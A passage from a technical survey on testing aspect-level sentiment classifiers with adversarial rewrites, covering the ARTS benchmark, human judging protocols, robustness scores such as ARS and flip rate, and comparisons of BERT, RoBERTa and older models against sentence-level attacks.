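Mamta and Ekbal describe the linguists' task once as labelling the sentiment toward the given aspect and once as labelling the overall polarity of the sentence. These tasks have different answers for one of their outputs, "air has higher resolution but the available fonts are tiny", which praises the resolution and criticizes the fonts. If the linguists labelled the whole sentence, the 80% is weak evidence about sentiment toward the aspect.

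The other problem would make 70% too low. The search stops at the first rewrite that fools the model. If a judge later rejects that rewrite, the attack might still have found a valid one had it continued. To find out, the tester has to rerun the search on the rejected sentences with a stricter filter and have people judge the new results.

The classifier is still not robust after any of these corrections. Even at the corrected rate, the attack would cause fair errors on 67% of the items that the model first got right. But this estimate is much less certain than a published rate with two decimal places would suggest.

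### A protocol for the judging

The failings of these studies suggest how to run a better one. For a test of an aspect-level classifier:

1. Draw a random sample of the successful attacks, or of the rewrites if the test set is static. Use all of them if the set is small enough.
2. Mix in unmodified test sentences, without telling the judges which are which.
3. Show each judge one version of a sentence only, with the target aspect marked, and ask for the sentiment toward that aspect.
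4. Offer "cannot tell" and "the text gives no opinion on this" as well as the three labels.
5. Collect at least three labels per item, and preferably five.
6. Drop items without a clear majority, and count how many there were.
7. Report the agreement between judges, the share of rewrites with the expected label and the same share for the originals.

Judges must not see the original while they label, because they could read its opinion into a garbled rewrite. A judge who has read "great service" will more easily see praise for the service in "continued concern". For the same reason, one person should not label both versions.

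The judges' labels on the originals provide the h in the correction above, and they can change the conclusion. If judges give the expected label to 80% of the rewrites and 82% of the originals, the attack changed almost none of the labels. If they give it to 98% of the originals instead, nearly a fifth of the rewrites no longer have the expected label.

When a rewrite is meant to reverse the label, judges should give the new label, and if they give the old one, the reversal has failed. A second round of judging is worth running only for rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. In that round, judges see both versions side by side, with the changed words highlighted, and say whether the meaning is the same.

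Dropping ambiguous items makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because people often disagree about the same indirect or mixed opinions that classifiers get wrong. A tester should apply the same rule to the original sentences and recalculate the model's original accuracy on those that remain. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure the effect of removing hard sentences.

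If 80% of the rewrites are valid, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a sample of 400 gives about four. Collecting five labels for each of the 638 SemEval laptop items would take 3,190 judgements.

### Who can do the judging

Crowdworkers can check labels and meaning, but a good record on the platform doesn't guarantee that they will do it well. Hauser and colleagues admitted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate above 98%. In a first trial, many of them still agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. They then added an explanation and an example, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch". Xu and colleagues required 80% on a quiz and put a control question on every page, but their workers still disagreed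 with the official label on 14% of ordinary reviews. Some of this disagreement may be due to the labels, which came from star ratings for the whole review.

Experts are the safer choice for small samples and for sentences with several opinions. The two native speakers who checked ARTS agreed on sentiment about 95% of the time, but many of those sentences were unmodified or produced by simple rules, so attacked text would probably cause more disagreement. Mamta and Ekbal report no agreement figure for their three linguists. None of these studies gave the same aspect-level sentences to both experts and crowdworkers, so the choice between them has to be based on a trial with known answers.

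The same trial could be used to check a large language model, which can label thousands of rewrites cheaply. High accuracy on SemEval sentences would be weak evidence of its reliability, though, because the reviews and their labels have been public since 2014 and the model may have been trained on them. Newly written sentences make a better trial, especially if they include opposed opinions and a few deliberately spoiled rewrites. The judge should also be a different model from the one under test and the one that wrote the rewrites, because if the models misread a sentence in the same way, the test would miss the error. The language model can then handle the clear cases, and people can label the rest and a random sample of the rewrites it accepted.

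## Scoring a model and reading the scores

Researchers use several scores for ARTS, and these can give very different results for the same answers. BERT's answers to the restaurant items come to 77% by one common score and 55% by another.

### Scores for the same answers

Plain accuracy is the share of all items, both originals and rewrites, that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy per strategy is the share it classifies correctly among the items from one rule, such as RevTgt. Both count every sentence separately.

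Xing and colleagues proposed the Aspect Robustness Score (ARS), which gives credit for an item only if the model classifies the original and all its rewrites correctly:

ARS = (original items that the model gets right together with all their rewrites) / (all original items)

An example from *DINER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how plain accuracy and ARS differ. The original sentence praises the food, the service and the atmosphere, and the target is the food. A fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly answered "positive" for this sentence and "negative" when RevTgt made the food "nasty". But it also answered "negative" when RevNon made the service "heedless" and when AddDiff appended complaints about the music and the staff, although the food was still "top notch" in both sentences. RoBERTa got two of the four sentences right, so its plain accuracy on this group is 50%, but the group adds nothing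 to its ARS.

The flip rate is the share of items first answered correctly on which the model then gets at least one rewrite wrong. If A is the accuracy on the original items, then

flip rate = 1 − ARS / A

"Flip" refers here to a change from right to wrong. On a RevTgt rewrite, a model usually goes wrong by keeping its old label.

The table shows these scores for the BERT model that Xing and colleagues tested. They published its accuracy on the originals, its accuracy for each rule and its ARS. The other figures follow from those and the number of items.

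| Score for BERT | Laptops | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original items | 77.6% | 83.0% |
| Plain accuracy on all items | 71.8% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy on the rewrites alone | 68.8% | 74.3% |
| ARS | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| Flip rate | 34.3% | 34.0% |

The flip rate is the closest of these to an attack success rate, because both start from items the model originally got right. But ARTS has at most three rewrites per item, while an attack can try many edits on each sentence. Mamta and Ekbal's success rate of 87% on laptop reviews therefore doesn't contradict BERT's flip rate of 34% here.

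The published figures give only a range for the flip rate of a single rule. Of the 466 laptop items with a RevTgt rewrite, BERT classified 387 correctly before the rewrite and 303 after it. If no item went from wrong to right, BERT failed on 84 of the 387 it first had right, or 22%. If all 79 original errors became correct answers, it failed on 163, or 42%. Errors can easily become correct by accident, because a model that wrongly calls a good screen bad will be right if it gives the same answer after RevTgt makes the screen bad. Accuracy per strategy counts this as correct, but ARS doesn't.

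### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Suppose a model gets 90% of the original items right and also 90% of the rewrites from each of the three rules. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets an original and all three rewrites right is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Its ARS is then about 66%, which is 24 points below its original accuracy, even though it is equally accurate on the rewrites.

Errors on four versions of one sentence are rarely independent, since the versions share most of their words. ARS would stay at 90% if all the errors fell on the same items, and would drop to 60% if no two fell on the same item. It therefore depends on how the errors cluster as well as how many there are.

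The ARS also depends on how many rewrites each item has. Of the 638 laptop items, 135 have all three rewrites, 331 have two, and the rest have only AddDiff. Of the 1,120 restaurant items, 444 have all three, 402 have two, and the rest have only AddDiff. The imaginary 90% model would therefore have an ARS of about 74% on laptops and 72% on restaurants. Adding a fourth rule to the test could lower the score but not raise it.

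By the same calculation, a model that got 77.59% of every kind of laptop item right, with independent errors, would have an ARS of about 48%. BERT scored 50.94%. BERT does lose accuracy on the rewrites, but its drop from 77.59% to 50.94% does not by itself show this.

A fairer measure of the loss in accuracy compares each rewrite with its source sentence. For laptops, BERT scored 81.4% on the source sentences, counting each one once per rewrite, and 68.8% on the rewrites. This loss of 12.5 points is less than half the 26.65-point gap between original accuracy and ARS. For restaurants, the loss is 12.8 points and the gap is 28.22.

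Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) report a much wider gap of the same kind in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They generated at least 100 versions of each of 1,000 film-review sentences by adding typing errors, and tested RoBERTa on them. At the lowest level of change, RoBERTa got 90.1% of the versions right on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the sentences. If the errors had been independent, almost no sentence would have had every version right, so the errors must have been heavily concentrated in certain sentences. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. The average estimates how often an ordinary typing error causes a wrong answer, and the worst-case figure estimates how often a persistent attacker could find one.

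ARS is similarly useful for exposing one-sided models. A program that always answers "positive" gets 47% plain accuracy on the laptop items, but it can earn ARS credit only for positive items that have no RevTgt rewrite. ARS is a poor measure of how much accuracy a model loses, and one model's ARS is not comparable with another's plain accuracy.

That mistake is easy to make because later papers often report plain accuracy on ARTS. *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a plain accuracy of 77.32% and an ARS of 59.06% for the large version of RoBERTa on laptops. It also calculates BERT-PT's plain accuracy, 73.37%. BERT-PT's ARS is 53.29%, so RoBERTa is better by about four points in plain accuracy and six in ARS. Comparing RoBERTa's plain accuracy with BERT-PT's ARS would wrongly suggest an improvement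 of 24 points.

### The 2020 results

Xing and colleagues tested eight aspect-level models. Five are older networks that do not use BERT: MemNet, GatedCNN, AttLSTM, TD-LSTM and GCN. The other three are BERT with the aspect in its input, BERT-PT, and CapsBERT, which passes BERT's output through another network. The "All items" columns show plain accuracy, calculated from the scores for each rule.

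| Model | Laptops: original | Laptops: all items | Laptops: ARS | Restaurants: original | Restaurants: all items | Restaurants: ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttLSTM | 67.55% | 48.6% | 9.87% | 75.98% | 55.4% | 14.64% |
| GatedCNN | 65.67% | 49.3% | 10.34% | 76.96% | 56.6% | 13.12% |
| MemNet | 64.42% | 53.9% | 16.93% | 75.18% | 59.0% | 21.52% |
| GCN | 72.41% | 56.7% | 19.91% | 77.86% | 63.9% | 24.73% |
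| TD-LSTM | 68.03% | 56.7% | 22.57% | 78.12% | 65.0% | 30.18% |
| CapsBERT | 77.12% | 59.5% | 25.86% | 83.48% | 77.8% | 55.36% |
| BERT | 77.59% | 71.8% | 50.94% | 83.04% | 77.1% | 54.82% |
| BERT-PT | 78.53% | 73.4% | 53.29% | 86.70% | 80.7% | 59.29% |

BERT-PT did best on every score. Four of the five older networks had an ARS below 20% on the laptop items, and their plain accuracy was also poor. AttLSTM got 1,954 of the 3,530 restaurant items right, one more than a program that always answers "positive". On the original items, it had beaten that program by 11 percentage points.

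The largest drop reported in the 2020 paper's abstract is 69.73%. This is the difference between original accuracy and ARS, so it includes the arithmetic effect, and it comes from a BERT baseline that never receives the aspect. The largest drop for an aspect-level model is GatedCNN's 63.84 points on restaurants. When each rewrite is compared with its own source, GatedCNN loses about 35 points, which is still a severe failure.

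### Which rewrites cause the errors

The next table shows the accuracy of BERT and BERT-PT before and after each kind of rewrite. The starting accuracy differs because RevTgt and RevNon apply only to some items, which are easier than average. The last column is for sentences rewritten with both RevNon and AddDiff, so the other existing aspects and the added ones all oppose the target's sentiment.

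| Model and data | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff | RevNon+AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, laptops | 83.05% → 65.02% | 93.33% → 71.85% | 77.59% → 71.00% | 93.33% → 68.15% |
| BERT-PT, laptops | 82.40% → 60.09% | 93.33% → 83.70% | 78.53% → 75.71% | 93.33% → 78.52% |
| BERT, restaurants | 90.07% → 63.00% | 91.44% → 83.33% | 83.04% → 79.20% | 91.44% → 76.58% |
| BERT-PT, restaurants | 92.20% → 72.81% | 92.57% → 81.76% | 86.70% → 80.27% | 92.57% → 78.60% |

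Both models have their lowest accuracy on RevTgt, where they lose 18 to 27 points. They often keep the same answer about the burgers when a reviewer's "tasty" becomes "terrible". The older networks almost never change their answer, and their RevTgt scores are between 23% and 36%. If every RevTgt rewrite has a new label, a model that never changed its answer could be right only on items it got wrong before the rewrite. For AttLSTM on laptops, those are 27.04% of the items, which is also its RevTgt accuracy.

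Distraction by other aspects is a smaller problem for the BERT models. Appending one to three opposed opinions lowers their accuracy by 3 to 7 points, and BERT-PT's drop on laptops is not statistically significant. When Xing and colleagues gradually increased the number of appended aspects to five, BERT-PT's accuracy on laptops stayed high.

RevNon usually lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The exception is BERT on laptops, which drops 21 points, more than it does on RevTgt. The laptop RevNon subset has only 135 items, and BERT-PT got 16 more of them right than BERT did, so the size of the exception is uncertain.

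Combining RevNon and AddDiff lowers the score by about as much as the two rules' separate losses added together. The combined loss is larger than that sum for BERT-PT on laptops and BERT on restaurants, and smaller in the other two rows. Xing and colleagues point to BERT-PT on laptops, where the combined loss is 14.81 points and the separate losses add up to 12.45. On 135 items, that difference is only about three sentences, and the comparison is inexact because the AddDiff loss comes from all 638 items. The results show that the effects of distractions accumulate, but not that distractions reinforce each other.

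Fei, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, added a set of restaurant sentences in which only the background wording changes. For example, "anyway we enjoy the journey" becomes "overall I enjoy the journey". BERT got 81.36% of this set right, far more than its 63.00% on RevTgt. A tester with time for only one kind of rewrite will probably learn most from reversing the sentiment toward the target.

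### Why the models fail

Xing and colleagues blame the training data, in which the aspects of a sentence seldom have different sentiments. Training BERT instead on MAMS, whose sentences mix sentiments, raised its ARS on restaurants from 54.82% to 62.77%. This supports their explanation, but MAMS also has about three times as many training items, which might have helped regardless of their content.

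Confusion between aspects cannot explain every missed reversal. The item counts imply that 224 of the 466 laptop reversals and 263 of the 846 restaurant reversals come from sentences with a single aspect, where there is no other aspect's opinion to confuse with the target's. Xing and colleagues do not report accuracy on these sentences separately. A tester who does can find out whether a model confuses the aspects or misreads the new opinion.

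A model may also learn to expect a particular label for a particular aspect. Wu and colleagues trained a model that received only the aspect. It did about as well on RevNon and AddDiff as on the original items, but worse on RevTgt. Such a model can only have learned which label usually goes with a word like "food", and reversing the sentiment toward the target makes that label wrong. They also note that over half of the targets in SemEval have only one kind of label, but this is weaker evidence, since a target that occurs only once necessarily has one label.

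Some errors probably come from the rewrites themselves. Liu and colleagues give the example "3d rendering not slows it down considerably", a reversed sentence that is labelled positive in the test but that the large RoBERTa model classified as negative. The misplaced "not" may have contributed to this error as much as the reversal did.

#### Position, pretraining and added layers

The eight models also differ in how they use the aspect. Among the older networks, TD-LSTM and GCN had the highest ARS, and both use the aspect's position in the sentence. Xing and colleagues conclude that using position makes a model more robust. For TD-LSTM, the scores by rule suggest a narrower benefit, as the TextFlint results did. On laptops, it got 60.66% of the AddDiff items right, compared with 39.66% to 56.58% for the three networks that do not use position. On RevTgt, it got 29.83%, barely above MemNet's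 28.33%.

Grammatical links between words are another way to connect an aspect with its opinion. Fei and colleagues report RevTgt scores on restaurants of 74.51% and 75.68% for two models that add such links to BERT, compared with 63.00% for BERT alone. But BERT's figures for all three rules match those of Xing and colleagues to the second decimal, so BERT may not have been trained in the same setup as the other two models. Results are less encouraging for GraphMerge, a 2021 model that combines several grammatical analyses of each sentence. Liu and colleagues list its ARS as 52.90% on laptops and 57.46% on restaurants, slightly below BERT-PT on both.

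Pretraining on general text is the factor most clearly associated with robustness. All three BERT models had a higher ARS than any of the five older networks on both datasets. The lowest RevTgt score among the BERT models was 57.73%, and the highest among the older networks was 35.62%.

The evidence for further pretraining on reviews is weaker, although Xing and colleagues call it the most effective measure for BERT models. BERT-PT's ARS is 2.35 points above BERT's on laptops, a difference of 15 items, and 4.47 points above it on restaurants. On laptops, BERT-PT did worse than BERT on reversals (RevTgt), with 280 correct answers to 303, but made up for this with higher accuracy on distractions. On restaurants, it gained a lot on reversals and lost a little on RevNon. If pretraining on reviews had improved the model's handling of opinion words, RevTgt accuracy should have risen on both datasets.

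CapsBERT shows that extra layers can make a model less robust without affecting its ordinary accuracy. On the original laptop items it is within half a point of BERT, but its ARS is half as high. It does reasonably well on laptop reversals (57.73%) and fails mainly on distractions, with 49.63% on RevNon, 45.14% on AddDiff and 24.44% on the combination. On restaurants its ARS is about the same as BERT's, which Xing and colleagues explain by noting that part of CapsBERT was tailored by hand to restaurant reviews.

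### Larger and newer models

RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT. Its base version has 124 million parameters and its large version 355 million. Several groups have fine-tuned both models on SemEval and tested them on ARTS. The table shows their restaurant results for models trained without methods that aim to improve robustness.

| Model | Tested by | Original | All items | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
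| BERT | Xing and colleagues | 83.04% | 77.1% | 54.82% |
| BERT | Liu and colleagues | 83.02% | 75.37% | 50.59% |
| BERT | Wu and colleagues | not listed | 78.56% | 57.86% |
| RoBERTa-base | Liu and colleagues | 86.25% | 79.44% | 56.30% |
| RoBERTa-base | Wu and colleagues | 85.18% | 79.26% | 59.96% |
| RoBERTa-large | Liu and colleagues | 86.73% | 81.33% | 59.48% |

The three ARS results for BERT differ by more than seven points, although all the groups trained and tested on the same reviews. Differences in training settings and random variation between runs can evidently matter as much as the choice of model, so comparisons within one paper are safer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ARS rose by almost six points from BERT to RoBERTa-base and by another three from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large. But their RoBERTa-large did no better than Wu and colleagues' RoBERTa-base, or than BERT-PT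 in 2020.

Progress is clearer on the laptop reviews. Wu and colleagues report an ARS of 49.53% for BERT and 56.27% for RoBERTa-base, and Liu and colleagues report 59.06% for RoBERTa-large. The accuracy for each rule shows where the gains come from.

| Model | RevTgt: laptops | RevTgt: restaurants | RevNon: laptops | RevNon: restaurants | AddDiff: laptops | AddDiff: restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
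| BERT (2020) | 65.02% | 63.00% | 71.85% | 83.33% | 71.00% | 79.20% |
| BERT-PT (2020) | 60.09% | 72.81% | 83.70% | 81.76% | 75.71% | 80.27% |
| RoBERTa-base (2024) | 62.45% | 64.06% | 85.93% | 82.66% | 76.33% | 83.48% |
| RoBERTa-large (2023) | 61.46% | 64.04% | 83.70% | 84.82% | 80.47% | 87.46% |

Appending aspects hardly lowers RoBERTa-large's scores. Its score fell two points on the laptop sentences and rose slightly on the restaurant ones. But it does no better on reversals than BERT did in 2020, and on restaurant reversals it scores almost nine points below BERT-PT.

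Bad labels can't account for most of the errors on the remaining RevTgt items, because the same RoBERTa-large reached 82.27% on the restaurant reversals after training on similar ones. The model can learn the distinction, but not from fine-tuning on ordinary reviews.

For much larger models, the best evidence comes from other tasks. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested more than 20 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 19 of them, the smallest with 60 million parameters, on datasets used in recent robustness papers.

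The best sentiment classifiers scored 94.5% and 95.7% on two sets of edited film reviews, at most about two points below their ordinary accuracy. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such tests are largely solved for fine-tuned sentiment classifiers. This result doesn't carry over to ARTS, because each review in their tests has a single sentiment label, so the models never had to separate opinions on different aspects.

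Models made more errors on other tasks in the same study. In one, a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Every fine-tuned model scored at least 89% on the ordinary test but much lower on simple CheckList tests, down to 51% for one small model. No model exceeded 95% on even half of the 53 tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters did not improve on an older one with 11 billion.

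Gupta and colleagues also prompted Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, with examples from ten contrast sets. They scored it by consistency, which, like ARS, requires a correct answer on every version. Consistency was well below accuracy on the original texts and was low on every dataset except the film reviews. Size helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can handle small changes of meaning. These results don't show whether fine-tuned models with billions of parameters still miss reversals on ARTS.

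The same study proposes a stricter score, which counts an attack as successful only if the model's answer becomes wrong, the correct label stays the same, and a separate detector fails to detect the attack. Under this rule, TextFooler's success rate against a version of GPT-2 on a language inference task fell from 94.9% to 6%. Much of this fall may be due to the detector, which had learned from TextFooler's own output. The sample was only 100 texts, and GPT-4 judged the labels with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. The 6% is useful for judging a whole system that includes a detector, but a tester judging the classifier alone needs the success rate corrected only for changed labels.

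### A checklist for a reported score

1. Find out which metric the score uses. Wu and colleagues report 79.26% accuracy, 70.47% F1 and 59.96% ARS for one RoBERTa on the restaurant set. Ma and colleagues report their ARTS classification results in F1, with 72.59% on laptops and 74.04% on restaurants for their best model, so these figures can't be set beside an ARS. The name of the metric may not be enough. Fei and colleagues list BERT's "accuracy" on the restaurant set as 66.23%, which matches neither the plain accuracy nor the ARS in any of the other papers.

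2. Trace copied figures back to their source. The results table in *DINER* gives an ARS of 14.70% for a baseline that scored 17.40% in the 2020 paper, apparently because two digits changed places. The text also gives ChatGPT the scores that the table lists for BERT.

3. Check the version of the data. The released ARTS has 1,877 laptop items and 3,530 restaurant items, including the originals. A different total means that somebody generated new rewrites, removed some or left out the originals. Any of these changes plain accuracy, and changing the number of rewrites per item also changes ARS.

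4. Look for the number of training runs and compare the claimed improvement with the margin of error. Liu and colleagues average five runs and Fei and colleagues ten for their own model. For an ARS near 50%, sampling error alone is about four points either way on laptops and three on restaurants. An improvement of one or two points from a single run is weak evidence, especially if the baseline comes from another paper.

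5. Ask who made the rewrites and how they chose them. Scores on fixed rewrites and scores under attack are not comparable. If the developers also trained their model on rewrites from the same rules, a high score may only show that it has learned those rules. Check, too, whether anybody judged the labels by hand.

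## Comparing aspect-level with sentence-level classifiers

It is hard to say whether an aspect-level classifier is easier to fool than a sentence-level one, because the two can have different right answers for the same text. The ARTS study comes closest to a direct comparison. Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of BERT, called BERT-Sent, that receives only the sentence and so has to give the same answer for every aspect.

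### BERT without the aspect

The table shows the accuracy of BERT-Sent and of BERT with the aspect in its input. The last row gives the Aspect Robustness Score (ARS).

| | BERT-Sent, laptops | BERT, laptops | BERT-Sent, restaurants | BERT, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 73.04% | 77.59% | 80.62% | 83.04% |
| RevTgt | 59.44% | 65.02% | 44.80% | 63.00% |
| RevNon | 42.22% | 71.85% | 57.21% | 83.33% |
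| AddDiff | 34.64% | 71.00% | 30.89% | 79.20% |
| RevNon+AddDiff | 11.85% | 68.15% | 11.94% | 76.58% |
| ARS | 17.40% | 50.94% | 10.89% | 54.82% |

On the original items, BERT with the aspect is only 4.6 points (29 items) better than BERT-Sent on laptops and 2.4 points (27 items) better on restaurants. On AddDiff, it is 36 points better on laptops and 48 points better on restaurants. BERT-Sent gets 53.3% of all 3,530 restaurant items right, less than the 55.3% a program would get by always answering "positive".

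ARTS has labels only for aspects, so this doesn't show that BERT-Sent is a brittle sentence-level classifier. In one AddDiff rewrite, complaints about the management, the music and the service follow praise for the food and the beer. A reader who had to give the whole text one label would probably choose negative. If BERT-Sent also outputs "negative", ARTS counts the item as wrong even though the label is correct for the sentence-level task.

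In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) suggest labelling a text that joins two others by dividing the label between their classes in proportion to the number of words from each text. By this rule, the rewritten food review, with 8 words of praise and 15 of complaint, is 35% positive and 65% negative as a whole, although its label for the food alone is positive.

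Combining RevNon and AddDiff creates the strongest conflict, because every other opinion in the sentence then opposes the one about the target. BERT-Sent gets 16 of the 135 laptop sentences right. A sentence-level classifier that always returned the majority opinion would get almost none of them right, so a good one should score this low. It is unknown whether BERT-Sent is good at sentence-level classification, because nobody labelled the overall sentiment of the ARTS sentences.

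The comparison shows that BERT uses the aspect when it has one. SemEval training data can mostly be classified without the aspect, so BERT could have learned to ignore it and act as a sentence-level classifier. Its AddDiff scores would then be near 35% and 31% rather than 71% and 79%. The two models were also trained with different code, since Xing and colleagues used the developers' code for BERT and wrote their own for BERT-Sent. That is unlikely to explain gaps of 36 and 48 points, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

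The smallest gap on rewritten items is for laptop reversals, where BERT got 303 of 466 right, BERT-PT 280 and BERT-Sent 277. About 48% of these reversals come from sentences with a single aspect, where the opinion about the target is usually also the opinion of the whole sentence. Among restaurant reversals, only 31% come from such sentences, and BERT-Sent is 18 points behind BERT. The older aspect-level networks did far worse on the laptop reversals even though they received the aspect. So the ability to detect that "tasty" has become "terrible" seems to come mainly from BERT's pretraining, while the aspect helps to match each opinion to its target.

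### BERT-Sent as a yardstick

Xing and colleagues included BERT-Sent as a reference for aspect-level models that no longer use the aspect. CapsBERT looks like one of these on the laptop reviews, where its scores on RevNon, AddDiff and the combination are much closer to BERT-Sent's than to BERT's.

GatedCNN has an even lower ARS on laptops (10.34%) than BERT-Sent, but it fails differently. It gets 78.52% of the RevNon items right but only 24.03% of the reversals, so its answer mostly stays the same when the sentence changes. The ARS alone would not show this difference, which is a good reason to report the sentence-level baseline's scores for each rule next to those of the model under test.

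BERT-Sent still performs poorly when trained on more varied data. After training on the mixed-sentiment sentences of MAMS, it scores 49.25% on the MAMS test set, compared with 84.51% for BERT. Its ARS on the ARTS restaurant items rises only from 10.89% to 12.95%.

Training on rewrites made by the ARTS rules has a much larger effect, raising BERT-Sent's ARS to 45.80% on restaurants and 53.92% on laptops. The laptop score is slightly higher than the 53.29% of BERT-PT without such training, although BERT-Sent's input still doesn't specify the aspect. BERT-Sent must have learned something about the rewrites themselves, possibly to ignore the end of a sentence, where AddDiff puts its new phrases. Anyone who trains an aspect-level model on such rewrites should also train a sentence-level baseline on them, because any gain that both models share may have nothing to do with the aspect.

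### The same attacks at both levels

Meaning-preserving attacks should allow a fairer comparison, because the correct answer stays the same for both kinds of classifier. The table lists results for fine-tuned BERT models. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each dataset, and the success rates for those tests are calculated from the two accuracies. The other figures come from studies by Wang, Bao and colleagues (SST-2), Hauser and colleagues (BERT-Attack on Yelp) and Mamta and Ekbal (laptop aspects). The table gives only the success rate for the first two of these.

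| Texts | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | TextFooler | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | TextFooler | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | TextFooler | | | 61% | |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | BERT-Attack | | | 87% | |
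| Yelp (business reviews) | BERT-Attack | | | 93% | |
| SemEval laptops, by aspect | BERT-Attack | 76.8% | 26.7% | 66% | 15.4% |

BERT-Attack is the only attack here with results at both levels, and it succeeds less often against the aspect-level classifier. This doesn't show that the aspect makes a model more robust, because the choice of attack changes the success rate by more than the difference between the two levels. Mamta and Ekbal's own attack succeeded on 87% of the same laptop items, as often as TextFooler does on MR.

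Starting accuracy is the simplest obstacle. TextFooler lowers the IMDB classifier's accuracy by 77.3 points, and a classifier that starts at 76.8% can't lose that many. A success rate avoids this problem because it counts only the items the model got right before the attack, though these items may be easier in one dataset than in another.

The share of changed words is a misleading measure when texts differ in length. TextFooler changes 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews and 16.7% in MR sentences. But an IMDB review averages 215 words and an MR sentence 20, so the attack changes about 13 words in a review and between three and four in a sentence. A longer text gives an attack more words to try, but it usually also contains more evidence for the right answer. These effects seem roughly to cancel out, since the success rates are 87% and 85%. The average laptop sentence has about 19 words, so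 MR and SST-2 sentences are the closest match in length.

The film and Yelp tests have two labels, while the aspect-level test has three. "Neutral" lies between the other two, so an attack may need to change a sentence less to move the prediction from positive to neutral than to negative. But with two labels, the prediction changes once the correct label's probability falls below 0.5. With three, the correct label can still be predicted at 0.4, so an attack may have to lower its probability further. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A tester can remove this difference in labels by leaving out neutral items and training both classifiers on two labels.

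The attack's settings also affect the comparison. In the Yelp test, for example, BERT-Attack had almost no similarity filter. When two tests use attacks of the same name but different filters, their results can differ by more than those of any two classifiers, as Morris and colleagues showed with their stricter version of TextFooler.

An attack on an aspect-level classifier has to leave the target aspect unchanged, while an attack on a sentence-level classifier can edit any word. If the tester protects the aspect only in the aspect-level test, the sentence-level classifier faces a stronger attack.

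Accuracy under attack also depends on the model. When TextFooler attacked classifiers on MR, accuracy fell to 2.8% for a convolutional network, 3.1% for an LSTM and 11.5% for BERT. Jin and colleagues used the same sentences for all three, so this difference comes from the models and the attack's search. Comparing an aspect-level BERT with a sentence-level LSTM would mix this difference with the effect of the aspect.

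Other sentence-level results are even less comparable. AdvGLUE's film sentences were selected because they fooled several models, and the attack on financial classifiers uses GPT-4o to rewrite whole sentences.

### Twenty public classifiers

Most of these results come from models that researchers trained for their own experiments. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, instead tested 20 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They took 100 texts from each of four sentiment datasets (SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon reviews) and ran six attacks on them, including TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger. Averaged over attacks and datasets, the attacks' success rate ranged from 30% for the most robust model to 78% for the least robust, with an overall average of 52.7%. TextFooler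 and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms, succeeded most often.

The range of 30% to 78% is a poor guide to how robust sentence-level sentiment classifiers are. Qin and colleagues count every wrong output on a rewritten text as a successful attack, apparently even if the model had also misclassified the original. Several of the models were not built to classify sentiment in English. One detects harassment in Spanish tweets, another classifies sentiment in Japanese, and others detect hate speech or signs of suicidal thoughts. Such models will often misclassify a film review regardless of the attack. The test texts also came from the datasets' training sections, which some of the models may have been trained on.

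The same problem affects another of their findings, that fine-tuning a public model further tends to make it less robust. They compared ten pairs of models, the second in each pair fine-tuned from the first. In the eight pairs with a BERT architecture, the success rate was on average 16.84 points higher for the second model. The two largest increases, of more than 30 and more than 35 points, were in pairs where the task changed, one from hate speech in tweets to harassment in Spanish tweets, and the other from financial sentiment to environmental, social and governance topics. These increases probably reflect the change of task more than a loss of robustness.

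When an attack on a text worked against the first model of a pair, an attack on the same text also worked against the second in 78.57% of cases, compared with 58.24% for texts in general. Models with a common origin evidently tend to fail on the same texts, so a tester should compare two such models text by text.

### The nearest study of both levels

None of these studies runs the same attack on both kinds of classifier, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. The closest is *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023). It is mainly about GPT-3.5 but also includes models fine-tuned for aspect-level sentiment in SemEval restaurant reviews and for overall sentiment in IMDB reviews. All the rewrites come from TextFlint, the toolkit of Gui and colleagues, and the aspect-level scores are close to those in the original TextFlint experiments.

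The table shows the aspect-aware BERT on the restaurant reviews and a large BERT on IMDB.

| Task | Rewrite | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Reverse the opinion on the target (RevTgt) | 90.32% | 64.70% |
| Aspect | Reverse the other opinions (RevNon) | 91.41% | 56.19% |
| Aspect | Append opposed opinions (AddDiff) | 90.32% | 81.23% |
| Whole review | Add a summary of a film | 95.12% | 94.97% |
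| Whole review | Add a summary about a person | 95.27% | 94.39% |
| Whole review | Replace a word with a double negative | 95.40% | 93.30% |
| Whole review | Swap film titles | 95.12% | 95.14% |
| Whole review | Swap people's names | 95.27% | 95.23% |

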